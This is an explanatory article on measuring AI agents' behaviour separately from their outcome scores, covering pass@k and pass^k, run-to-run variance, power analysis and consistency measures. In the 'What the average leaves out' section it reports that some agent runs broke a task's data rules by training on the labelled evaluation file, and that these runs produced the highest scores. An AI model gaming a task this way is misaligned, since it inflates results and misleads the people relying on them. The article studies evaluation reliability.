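# Measuring How AI Agents Behave Separately from How Well They Score

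## What an agent evaluation records: runs, scores and behaviour

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It uses tools such as a command line, a web browser or a company's database, and chooses each step based on the result of the last one. To do this, the model needs a harness (often called a "scaffold"), which is software that passes the model its instructions, carries out the commands it writes, keeps its memory and ends the attempt when time runs out. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, treats an evaluation of an agent as an evaluation of the model and harness together. A result therefore applies to that combination, and the same model in a different harness is a different agent.

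An agent evaluation gives an AI agent a series of tasks and grades what it produces. A run, also called a trial or a sample, is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first instruction to the end. The trajectory is the ordered log of the run: the agent's messages and actions and the environment's responses. The outcome score is the grade for the run's result, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. Benchmark tables consist almost entirely of averaged outcome scores. A smaller body of work also records how the agent went about the task, and studies that record before relating it to success. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) now analyses trajectories from its evaluations alongside the outcome statistics, partly because a software bug can lower a pass rate and make an agent look less able than it is.

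### One coding task, from instruction to grade

The best-known coding tasks for agents are in *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023), which collects 2,294 real problems from 12 popular Python projects. Each task pairs an issue (a bug report or feature request) with the code as it stood before the developers dealt with it. One task concerns the Paginator in Django, a framework for building websites. The Paginator splits a long list into pages, and the issue is a request for a small addition so that a program can loop over the pages directly.

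The agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of the code. The model writes a command, the harness executes it, and the output goes back into the model's context before the model writes the next command. The agent uses these commands to search the code, read and edit files, and perhaps run tests. The length of a run is limited. In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026), the mini-swe-agent harness stops a run after 250 steps or two hours. At the end, the harness extracts a patch, a file that lists the changed lines.

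Grading code then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the developers' own fix and passed after it, so they check whether the agent solved the problem. The pass-to-pass tests check that everything else still works. The run scores 1 only if every test in both groups passes. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that a run whose patch fixes the bug but breaks something else gets the same 0 as a run that never produced a valid patch.

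*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), a study of 60,000 runs, compares two runs of one agent on this Django task. The model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). The wording differed slightly at the 94th, and the first commands then differed. In one run, the agent assumed it knew the right file and searched only there; in the other, it searched a whole directory. The narrow search led to a patch that put the new code in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax, so the run failed. The wide search led to the right place, and the run passed. The scores, 0 for the first run and 1 for the second, don't record how the agent searched.

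### Pass rates over repeated runs

One run per task is weak evidence because a second run may end differently. Evaluators who repeat the task can estimate three probabilities. pass@1 is the chance that one run succeeds. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which matters when someone can check several attempts and keep a good one. pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of customer-service conversations, introduced pass^k because an airline's booking agent has to get the same request right every time.

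If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the three quantities are p, 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k. Nobody knows p, though. The evaluator has m runs, of which c succeeded, and estimates

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}.$$

The denominator counts the ways to pick k runs out of the m. The numerator counts the picks that contain only failures in the formula for pass@k, and only successes in the formula for pass^k. When k = 1, both formulas reduce to c/m. A benchmark's figure is the average of these estimates over its tasks.

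If a task has m = 10 runs and c = 5 successes, there are 120 ways to pick k = 3 runs. Ten of these picks contain only failures and ten contain only successes, so pass@3 is 1 − 10/120, or about 0.917, and pass^3 is 10/120, or about 0.083.

| k | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.778 | 0.222 |
| 3 | 0.917 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.004 |

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the counting estimator for pass@k, shows that putting c/m straight into 1 − (1 − p)^k instead gives a biased estimate. For a task with a true p of 0.5, pass@3 is 0.875, but this shortcut averages about 0.838 over many batches of ten runs. The equivalent shortcut for pass^3 overestimates, averaging about 0.163 when the true value is 0.125.

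Pass@k and pass^k can differ widely on real benchmarks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, with 20 runs per task. Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, at 93.89%, but its pass^20 was only 17.60%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on pass@1 and second on pass^20, so the ranking of models also depends on the measure used.

Averaging over tasks also hides how an agent's success rate varies from task to task, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) discuss at length in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. Suppose one agent solves the same half of its tasks on every run and never solves the rest, while another has an even chance of solving each task. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but the first has a pass^3 of 0.5 and the second 0.125.

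These figures are useful, but they are all calculated only from 1s and 0s. Ten runs that took the same route and ten runs that took ten different routes produce the same table if each set has five successes.

### The behaviour record

An evaluator needs a behaviour record to tell those two sets apart. This record describes how a run was carried out, without using its outcome score. For the Django task, it might note where the agent searched first, how many files it read before its first edit, and whether it ran the tests before stopping. The record is much shorter than the trajectory, so whoever writes it has to choose what to include. They also have to take care to leave out the score, which the logs often contain. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from AISI and partner institutions, includes the original task scores among the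 things a log may hold. It calls those scores "primary" and whatever analysts later find in the logs "secondary".

A strategy is a group of runs whose behaviour records are alike by a stated rule. The two Django runs followed different strategies if runs are grouped by the scope of the first search, but the same strategy if they are grouped only by whether the agent searched before editing. Either rule is valid, so readers need to know which one was used to interpret a claim about an agent's strategies.

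Behavioural diversity is how much the behaviour records differ across runs, regardless of their scores. One simple measure is the share of pairs in which the two runs use different strategies. If six of ten runs search widely and four search narrowly, 24 of the 45 possible pairs are mixed, so diversity is 0.53. If all ten search widely, it is 0.

### Same or different behaviour, same or different outcome

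Two runs can agree in behaviour only, in outcome only, in both or in neither. The table shows an example of each for an invented task in which a function that reads dates crashes on empty input.

| Behaviour | Outcome | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | find function, read file, add check for empty input, run tests: 1 | find function, read file, add check for empty input, run tests: 1 |
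| Same | Different | find function, read file, add check for empty input, run tests: 1 | find function, read file, add check for empty input, run tests: 0 |
| Different | Same | find function, read file, add check for empty input, run tests: 1 | read whole package, rewrite date reader, submit untested: 1 |
| Different | Different | find function, read file, add check for empty input, run tests: 1 | change one caller to avoid empty input, submit untested: 0 |

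Comparing two runs by both score and behaviour gives four possible situations, but someone who has only the scores can distinguish just two. Two scores of 1 are equally consistent with an agent that did the same thing twice and an agent that made a small repair in one run and rewrote the component in the next. (Reaching the same end by different routes is called equifinality.) A 1 and a 0 may come from two approaches, one of them bad, or from a single approach that sometimes works.

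In the second row, the same recorded actions have different results. This can happen because the record leaves out a detail, such as a difference between the two checks for empty input, or because the grading differs. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports the effect of regrading stored trajectories from a successor of τ-bench with new criteria or a rebuilt environment. Results changed by between −7 and +2.5 points on airline tasks and by as much as −82 points on telecom tasks. The agents' behaviour in those trajectories was fixed, so the whole change came from the grading.

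Outcome noise is the variation in scores that remains when the strategy, and so the chance of success, is held fixed. Two runs of a strategy that works half the time will get different scores half the time, so one run scoring 1 and another scoring 0 is weak evidence that the agent did anything different. Matching scores are also weak evidence that the agent behaved the same way, because two quite different strategies that each succeed nine times in ten will get the same score in 82% of pairs of runs.

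### Why runs of one agent on one task differ

The most direct cause is sampling. A language model does not output a next token; it computes a score for every token it could write next, and a separate procedure turns the scores into probabilities and usually draws one at random. For scores z and a setting called the temperature, T, token i has probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

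*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent with four possible next moves, each simplified to one token, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the agent looks up the order with probability 0.637, escalates the case with probability 0.202, asks a question with probability 0.142 and refuses with probability 0.019, so more than a third of runs open with something other than the most likely move. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the most likely move rises to 0.869. While a different token may change only the phrasing of a chatbot's reply, it can make an agent issue a different command. That command brings back a different response, and the model conditions everything afterwards on that response.

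Setting the temperature to zero makes the procedure take the top-scoring token every time. Runs can still differ, as the two Django runs did at that setting, because of the hardware and software that run the model. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve set-ups that differed in the type of processor, the number of processors and how many requests the system handled together. In one example, the model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one answer, but "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in another, so the top-scoring token changed. On a mathematics competition, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the set-ups under a common low-precision number format, and zero under a more precise one.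 That competition has only 30 questions, so 9.15 points is about three answers. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about one point.

A customer of a commercial model cannot keep these conditions constant. Providers process many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch varies with the load on the system. This can change the order of the arithmetic, and therefore how the results are rounded. In an analysis quoted by Willison (2025), the company Thinking Machines Lab describes this varying load as the main reason hosted models give different answers to the same input.

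The environment changes too. In τ-bench a second language model plays the customer, and its replies vary from run to run. Memory and time limits also determine which plans can work. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a statistics task on which some models begin by installing a large set of standard software packages. The installation succeeds when there is plenty of memory but crashes when there is little. Across all of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the benchmark containing this task, the success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no memory or processor cap than under strict limits. Tasks can also change in the months after release. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 were faulty, and that in 43% of the faulty ones something outside the task, such as a software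 package or a web page, had since changed.

Environmental causes can also make runs fail together, whereas the formulas for pass@k and pass^k assume that runs are independent. If an overloaded server spoils all ten runs in an afternoon, those ten failures give little more information than one.

Researchers have responded to run-to-run variation in four ways, and many combine several of them. One is to treat it as noise and average over enough runs that it no longer obscures the comparison between agents. Another is to treat it as a defect, because an agent that handles the same request differently from one day to the next is less dependable, even when its average score is high. A third is to judge how an agent succeeds as well as whether it does, since two runs with equal scores can deserve different verdicts if one broke a rule or did needless damage. The fourth is to map the variation by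 recording which strategies an agent uses and finding out which of them go with good outcomes.

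## The view that differences between runs are noise to be averaged out

On this view, an agent has a true success rate on a set of tasks, and each run gives a noisy estimate of it. Differences between runs matter only because they make the estimate less precise. The remedy is to repeat the tasks until the average is precise enough for the decision at hand.

There are good reasons to hold this view. A person who asks an agent to fix a bug wants the bug fixed, and usually doesn't care which files the agent read first. Tests grade a patch in seconds and anyone can rerun them, whereas a description of behaviour depends on what the describer chose to include. An evaluator who makes that choice after seeing the runs can pick whatever makes a favoured agent look better, and naming one measure in advance prevents this.

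Selecting results after the fact can mislead evaluators even when they look only at scores. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, describes three attempts to improve a coding agent built on Gemma 4 E4B, a small model from Google. In each attempt, several variants and the unchanged original ran on the same 48 tasks, and the variant with the most successes was then tested on new tasks. The three winners led the original by 6.2, 1.0 and 5.2 percentage points on the first set of tasks. On the new tasks, the differences were −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 points. Nguyen estimates that even when none of five variants is better than the original, the best of them will lead it by 2.4 points on average.

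The rule for accepting a variant was fixed before those tests. It required, among other things, a gain of at least 3.45 points and a p-value (the probability of a gain at least that large if the variant were no better) of at most 0.025. Even the third winner failed, with p = 0.04. In simulations of variants with no effect, the rule accepted fewer than 2%. That rose to 32% to 41% if the evaluator could drop the worst tasks after seeing the results, and an evaluator who works from trajectories has many more things to leave out.

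### Ten repeats of SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much a benchmark score varies when nothing about the agent changes. They used SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 human-checked SWE-bench tasks, and three models: Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. They ran each model in two harnesses, a minimal one they wrote themselves (nano-agent) and a fuller one called R2E-Gym. They tested each of these six agents at its developers' recommended temperature and at temperature zero, which made twelve configurations. They ran each configuration ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs.

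Most papers report scores from a single run of each task. To see how much such scores vary, Bjarnason and colleagues treated each repeat of the benchmark as a separate result. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym solved 23.9% of tasks on average, but its ten scores ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. Across the twelve configurations, the gap between the lowest and highest score was 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. The standard deviation is the better figure to apply to other studies, because the gap widens as the number of repeats grows. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single-run scores of the same agent will differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time, and published improvements are often no larger than 2 points.

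Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores stable. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym still scored from 19.8% to 25.2%. The standard deviation was higher at zero than at the recommended temperature for four of the six agents and the same for the other two. However, a standard deviation estimated from ten repeats is uncertain by about a quarter, so this is only weak evidence that scores vary more at temperature zero. Causes of variation such as changing server load are unrelated to the agent's ability, which favours the view that the differences should be averaged out.

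SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its value as a test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports growing contamination, meaning that models have seen the problems or their solutions in training. OpenAI also reviewed the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research group, now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* results page "Flawed". The measurements of run-to-run noise are still valid, since scores can fluctuate whether or not the tests are right. But repeating runs doesn't correct for a faulty test. If the test rejects an agent's correct patch in each of ten runs, the score will consistently be 0 even though the agent solved the task every time.

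### When two texts part

Bjarnason and colleagues also looked for the point at which runs begin to differ. For two runs i and j of the same task, their first-token divergence is the position of the first token that is not the same in both:

$$\tau_{\text{div}}(i,j) = \min\{k : t_k^i \neq t_k^j\}$$

For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position was the 5th token at a temperature of 1.0 and the 56th at zero. For Qwen3-32B, it was the 9th at the recommended temperature and the 32nd at zero. Even these later positions fall within roughly the first 1% of a trajectory.

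The measure is easy to compute and needs no judgement, but it registers any difference in wording. Random sampling makes an early difference almost inevitable. If two runs have a 90% chance of choosing the same token at each position, more than half of all pairs will differ by the seventh token. One run may begin "Let me search" and another "Let me check", and both may then open the same file and make the same edit. Bjarnason and colleagues expect runs to drift apart in meaning too, because the model conditions on everything written so far. Their evidence is the Django example, in which a change of phrasing preceded a different search, but they did not measure how often that happens.

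Work on other systems gives reason for caution. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) studied conversations between models and found that the highest temperatures reduced the variety of meaning within a conversation, even though they made the choice of tokens more random. *AgentDiff* (2026) compared runs before and after a change to the task's wording and found that the first actions often matched, while the agent's reasoning diverged from the second step on.

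Comparing actions instead of tokens helps only partly. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) gives an example in which two runs arrange the same trip. One books the hotel and then the flight, while the other books them in the opposite order, and both end with a confirmed trip. A method that compares the actions step by step counts the first two steps as contradictions. Whether the runs followed different strategies depends on the rule for grouping them, and knowing where they first differ does not provide that rule.

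### How many repeats to run

The practical advice from Bjarnason and colleagues is to estimate pass@1 from several runs per task, to report pass@k and pass^k beside it, and to choose the number of repeats by power analysis. Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference that really exists. Suppose two agents truly differ by Δ points, and each agent's benchmark score has a standard deviation of σ points from one repeat to the next. The number of repeats that each agent needs is

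$$n \ge 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

The two z values, taken from the normal distribution, are 1.96 for a 5% risk of declaring a difference where there is none and 0.84 for 80% power, so n is about 15.7 × σ²/Δ². The table gives n for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues observed.

| True difference | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 |
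|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of repeats needed. Each repeat here is a pass over all 500 tasks, so detecting a 1-point gain at the median σ takes 18,000 runs per agent. Few research groups can pay for that, and many published gains are small. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) collected the margins reported in nine papers on methods for improving agents automatically. The median margin was 3.4 points, and the lower quartile was 1.2. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, an evaluator would need 23 independent runs of each method to identify a true gap of 3.4 points and 181 to identify one of 1.2 points.

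A benchmark score is fairly steady between runs because gains on some tasks partly cancel losses on others. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents make programs run faster, an agent's reward on a single task varied by an average of 6.9 to 13.2 points between runs, but its score over the whole benchmark varied by only 0.6 to 3.9. The ranking of agents hardly changed over three rounds.

A company that wants an agent for one particular job does not get this benefit. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six harness-model pairings 52 times. They scored each resulting program by the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The typical standard deviation among runs of one pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings'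 averages. Comparing two pairings on three runs each put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the pairings apart reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

### More repeats or more tasks

The power calculation above treats the tasks as fixed, so an evaluator can use it to judge whether one agent would beat another again on the same 500 tasks. Most readers of a benchmark want to know how the agents compare on tasks in general, and for them the choice of tasks adds further uncertainty.

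The intraclass correlation (ICC) separates the two sources. If σ_b² is the variance between tasks in the agent's success rate, and σ_w² is the average variance between runs of the same task, then

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

The ICC distinguishes the two agents from the earlier example, which both have a pass@1 of 0.5. It is 1 for the agent that always solves the same half of its tasks and 0 for the agent with an even chance of solving each task.

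Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, applied the ICC to two benchmarks of question answering: GAIA, whose questions call for tools and several steps of reasoning, and FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several documents. They ran most agents 64 times per question. With web search, the older OpenAI models GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave these results:

| Questions | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o ICC | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 ICC |
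|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, level 1 | 22.7% | 0.561 | 62.3% | 0.774 |
| GAIA, level 2 | 23.2% | 0.662 | 54.2% | 0.745 |
| GAIA, level 3 (hardest) | 6.6% | 0.304 | 44.2% | 0.629 |
| FRAMES (50 questions) | 63.5% | 0.735 | 77.3% | 0.496 |

Mustahsan and colleagues take a higher ICC as a sign of a more consistent agent, and advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises as well. But the ICC is a ratio, and it can rise because tasks differ more as well as because runs differ less. On the hardest GAIA questions, the published variances imply a σ_w² of about 0.044 for GPT-4o and 0.094 for GPT-5, so two runs on the same question would disagree about 9% of the time for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-5. GPT-4o was more consistent because it nearly always failed. Its ICC was still low, because it did about equally badly on almost all the questions, which left little variance between them. Reporting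 σ_w² beside the ICC, as Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend, shows how much the runs themselves differ.

The two variances also determine how best to spend a budget. With n tasks and T runs of each, the variance of the average score, as an estimate for tasks in general, is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT}$$

More runs per task shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both. If σ_b² is five times σ_w², 400 runs spread over 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 400 runs spread over ten. After 3,200 runs of GPT-5 on FRAMES, the 95% interval was still about 8.5 points either way, because there were only 50 questions. If the estimate is meant to cover only those 50 questions, the variances imply an interval of about 1 point either way.

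Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) showed in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* that even infinitely many runs per task reduce the variance by a factor of at most 1/ICC. They tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs for each of two prompts, and found a median factor of 1.34. Repeats could therefore narrow the typical confidence interval by no more than 14%. About 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs, so there was little noise to average away. They recommend running each problem two or three times, which is enough to estimate both variances, and spending the rest of the budget on more problems. However, these models wrote a single answer at a low temperature, and repeats may help more with agents, whose runs are longer.

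Mustahsan and colleagues suggest more repeats, 8 to 16 for the easier questions and at least 32 for the hardest, because their ICC estimates kept falling up to those numbers of runs. GPT-4o's ICC on level 1 of GAIA fell from 0.648 with two runs per question to 0.561 with 64. Most of that fall is an artefact of the method, which estimates σ_b² from the spread of the questions' average scores. With few runs, those averages still contain run-to-run noise. Even if the true ICC were 0.56, this noise would raise the two-run estimate to about 0.64. Zhou and colleagues subtract the noise first, which is one reason they need only a small pilot.

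### Agents whose scores barely move

Later measurements on agents also show that much of the apparent randomness comes from differences between tasks. Nguyen's unchanged agent ran four times on each of 128 tasks in each of two separate sessions. It succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in the first session and 97 in the second, a difference of 1.17 percentage points. If every run had the same 19.5% chance of success, the standard deviation of a session's score would be 1.75 points. Variation within tasks gives a standard deviation of only 1.01 points. Its variance is 34% of the binomial variance, which corresponds to an ICC of about 0.66. The variation is this small because the agent failed 83 tasks in all eight runs and solved ten in all eight, so only the other 35 contributed any noise.

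The same experiments show that there can be good evidence of an improvement on a fixed set of tasks but not on new ones. The variant that gained 4.10 points was ahead by 2.9 standard deviations of run-to-run noise, so it very probably was better on those 128 tasks. It failed Nguyen's rule because the tasks came from only 19 code repositories, and the gain varied too much among them to support a claim about other repositories.

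A stronger agent can vary even less between runs. In *CUA-Speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its low reasoning setting, five times on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard. It scored 91.62% four times and 87.62% once. On 48 of the 50 tasks, all five runs received identical scores. The agent failed each of the other two tasks once, in the same run, which accounts for the whole 4-point drop. Allowing five attempts instead of one raised the share of fully solved tasks only from 87.2% to 88.0%.

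The average score can be stable, though, even when results on individual tasks vary between runs. In *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, five repeats with the model GLM-5.1 gave overall scores with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but half of the 32 test cases passed in some repeats and failed in others.

### What the average leaves out

With enough runs and tasks, averaging gives a precise success rate, but it doesn't show how the runs succeeded. Ten of the 312 runs in the flight-delay experiment broke the task's rules on data, for example by training on the labelled evaluation file, and they included the seven highest scores. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka removed these runs, the best score fell from 0.8293 to 0.7695, but the spread between the pairings' averages hardly changed, so the averages alone would not have revealed the rule-breaking.

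A stable score also doesn't show that the agent did the same thing each time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats close agreement between repeats as evidence that the scoring is stable, not that the agent is. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to clean up a column of film titles in a spreadsheet. All five runs received full credit, but they took 7, 6, 5, 6 and 2 batches of actions. In the longest run, the agent entered separate formulas for successive rows. In the shortest, it selected the whole column, filled it with one formula and saved the file, which took 40 seconds compared with 97 for the longest run. Scoring fifty more runs would give a more precise success rate for this task but wouldn't show that the agent has a quick way and a slow way of doing it.

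## The view that inconsistent behaviour is a defect in its own right

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that inconsistency is a fault regardless of the average score. In their example, an airline's agent receives the same refund request five times under the same policy, approving it three times and denying it twice. More runs would give a more precise approval rate, but customers in identical positions would still get different answers. They apply the argument to behaviour as well as results, including behaviour in successful runs.

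Inconsistent behaviour causes trouble for people who audit an agent, pay for it or build on its work. An auditor has more to check when the procedure changes from run to run, and each new procedure may fail in its own way. A finance department can't budget for a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens and 3 tool calls on one run, then 50,000 tokens and 47 tool calls on an identical request. A coding agent adding input validation to a login form may start with the web page, the server or the tests. Any of these orders can produce working code, but the variation makes the changes harder to review and undo.

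The argument comes from safety engineering. Aviation standards require flight-critical software to behave deterministically, and rail standards require signalling equipment to respond predictably so that trains don't receive conflicting permissions. Engineers treat high variance as a liability even when average performance is acceptable. Rabanser and colleagues derive four parts of reliability from such standards: consistency, or repeatable behaviour under the same conditions; robustness to changed conditions; predictability, which includes whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate; and safety, or limited harm when something goes wrong.

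Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy with classical engineering is incomplete. In that field, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Nobody has yet agreed what counts as a failure for an AI agent, which tasks it will meet or which conditions a guarantee would cover. They therefore offer their measures as a working substitute.

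### Measuring outcomes, actions and resources

To measure outcome consistency, an evaluator runs each task K times and finds p̂, the share of those runs that succeed. The task's score is

$$c = (2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

and the agent's outcome consistency, C_out, is the average of these scores over all the tasks.

The variance of a pass-or-fail result with success rate p is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². A task with five successes in ten runs scores 0, a task with nine successes scores 0.64 and a task with ten scores 1. The measure is symmetrical, so a task with one success in ten also scores 0.64, and a task that the agent always fails scores 1.

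Having few runs per task inflates this score. If an agent has an even chance of success on every task, its true score is 0, but its average score with five runs is 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all agree. With K runs per task, a true score of C becomes C + (1 − C)/K on average. Accuracy also constrains the score, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. An agent that succeeds in 95% of its runs cannot score below 0.81, while one that succeeds in half of them can score anything from 0 to 1.

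To compare behaviour, Rabanser and colleagues reduce each trajectory to a sequence of action types, such as search, read, edit and test. One of their measures looks only at how often each type occurs. If P and Q are the action frequencies in two runs, and M is the average of P and Q, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the runs is

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{M(a)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_a Q(a)\log_2\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)}$$

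This measure is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when the runs have no action type in common. The other measure is the edit distance (Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. Rabanser and colleagues normalise it by the length of the longer sequence. For both measures, the consistency score is 1 minus the measure's average over all pairs of runs of the same task, averaged over tasks.

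The table compares two short runs with a run that searches, reads, edits and tests.

| Other run | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Normalised edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| read, search, edit, test | 0 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| search, read, edit, edit | 0.16 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

Swapping the first two steps does not change the divergence. It does change the edit distance, but by more than replacing the test with another edit does, even though a code reviewer would mind the replacement much more. Neither measure reflects an action's content or consequences, so the narrow and wide searches in the two Django runs would both count as "search".

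Resource consistency compares quantities such as cost, time and the number of calls to the model. For each resource, the coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation across runs divided by the mean. If v is the average CV over all the resources, the score is

$$C_{\text{res}} = e^{-v}$$

For the two data-analysis runs described above, the CV is 0.96 for tokens and 0.88 for tool calls, so the score is 0.40.

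Princeton University's *Methodology* page, which predates the final version of the paper, defines the trajectory measures slightly differently. It uses the square root of the divergence, which would raise the 0.16 in the table to 0.39. It also compares only successful runs, because failed runs may vary for unrelated reasons. Outcome scores therefore determine which runs are compared, and an agent that behaves erratically only when it fails receives no penalty.

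### Results for fifteen models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 airline tasks that contain errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. They set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, and note that this may overstate the consistency of agents that perform best at a higher temperature.

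The project's website, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists each of the 15 agents' scores, averaged over the two benchmarks. Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87, consistency of action frequencies from 0.77 to 0.90, consistency of action order from 0.58 to 0.78, and resource consistency from 0.68 to 0.81.

The table shows three of the models on each benchmark. The GAIA figures come from Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. The τ-bench figures come from the website's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

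| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome | Action frequencies | Action order | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, GAIA | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2, GAIA | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
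| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, accuracy on GAIA nearly doubled, but outcome consistency barely changed and action frequencies became less consistent. GPT-5.5's outcome score of 0.60 would be about 0.50 if using only five runs had not inflated it. Its resource score of 0.61 means the standard deviation of its resource use was typically about half the mean. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 was better on every measure.

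Rabanser and colleagues see the same contrast across all the models, with moderate gains in reliability on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. They suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier. For many GAIA questions, the agent uses the live web, where it may find different content on each run, so part of the variation may come from the changing content rather than from the agent. They also found that smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of solving a task.

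Agents generally scored much higher for action frequencies than for action order. Rabanser and colleagues call this a "what but not when" pattern and attribute it to weak planning. Part of the gap follows from the measures themselves, though. Two runs with different action frequencies must also differ in sequence, while the reverse is not true, and under the paper's formula the divergence can never exceed the normalised edit distance. The frequency score therefore cannot be the lower of the two. A large gap could still be a sign of unstable planning, but judging that would take a baseline, such as the same actions in random order. (Taking the square root of the divergence, as on the methodology page, removes the guarantee.)

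The website also explains two corrections made since the preprint, including one to the formula for outcome consistency. The original formula gave a score of 0 to any task on which the five runs disagreed, so an agent's score was in effect the share of tasks on which all five agreed. An older table, Princeton University's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, has scores from 0.31 to 0.77, which correspond to 8 and 20 of the 26 tasks. Four successes in five used to count the same as two or three, but now score 0.36. Figures quoted from the preprint therefore make agents look less consistent than the corrected formula does.

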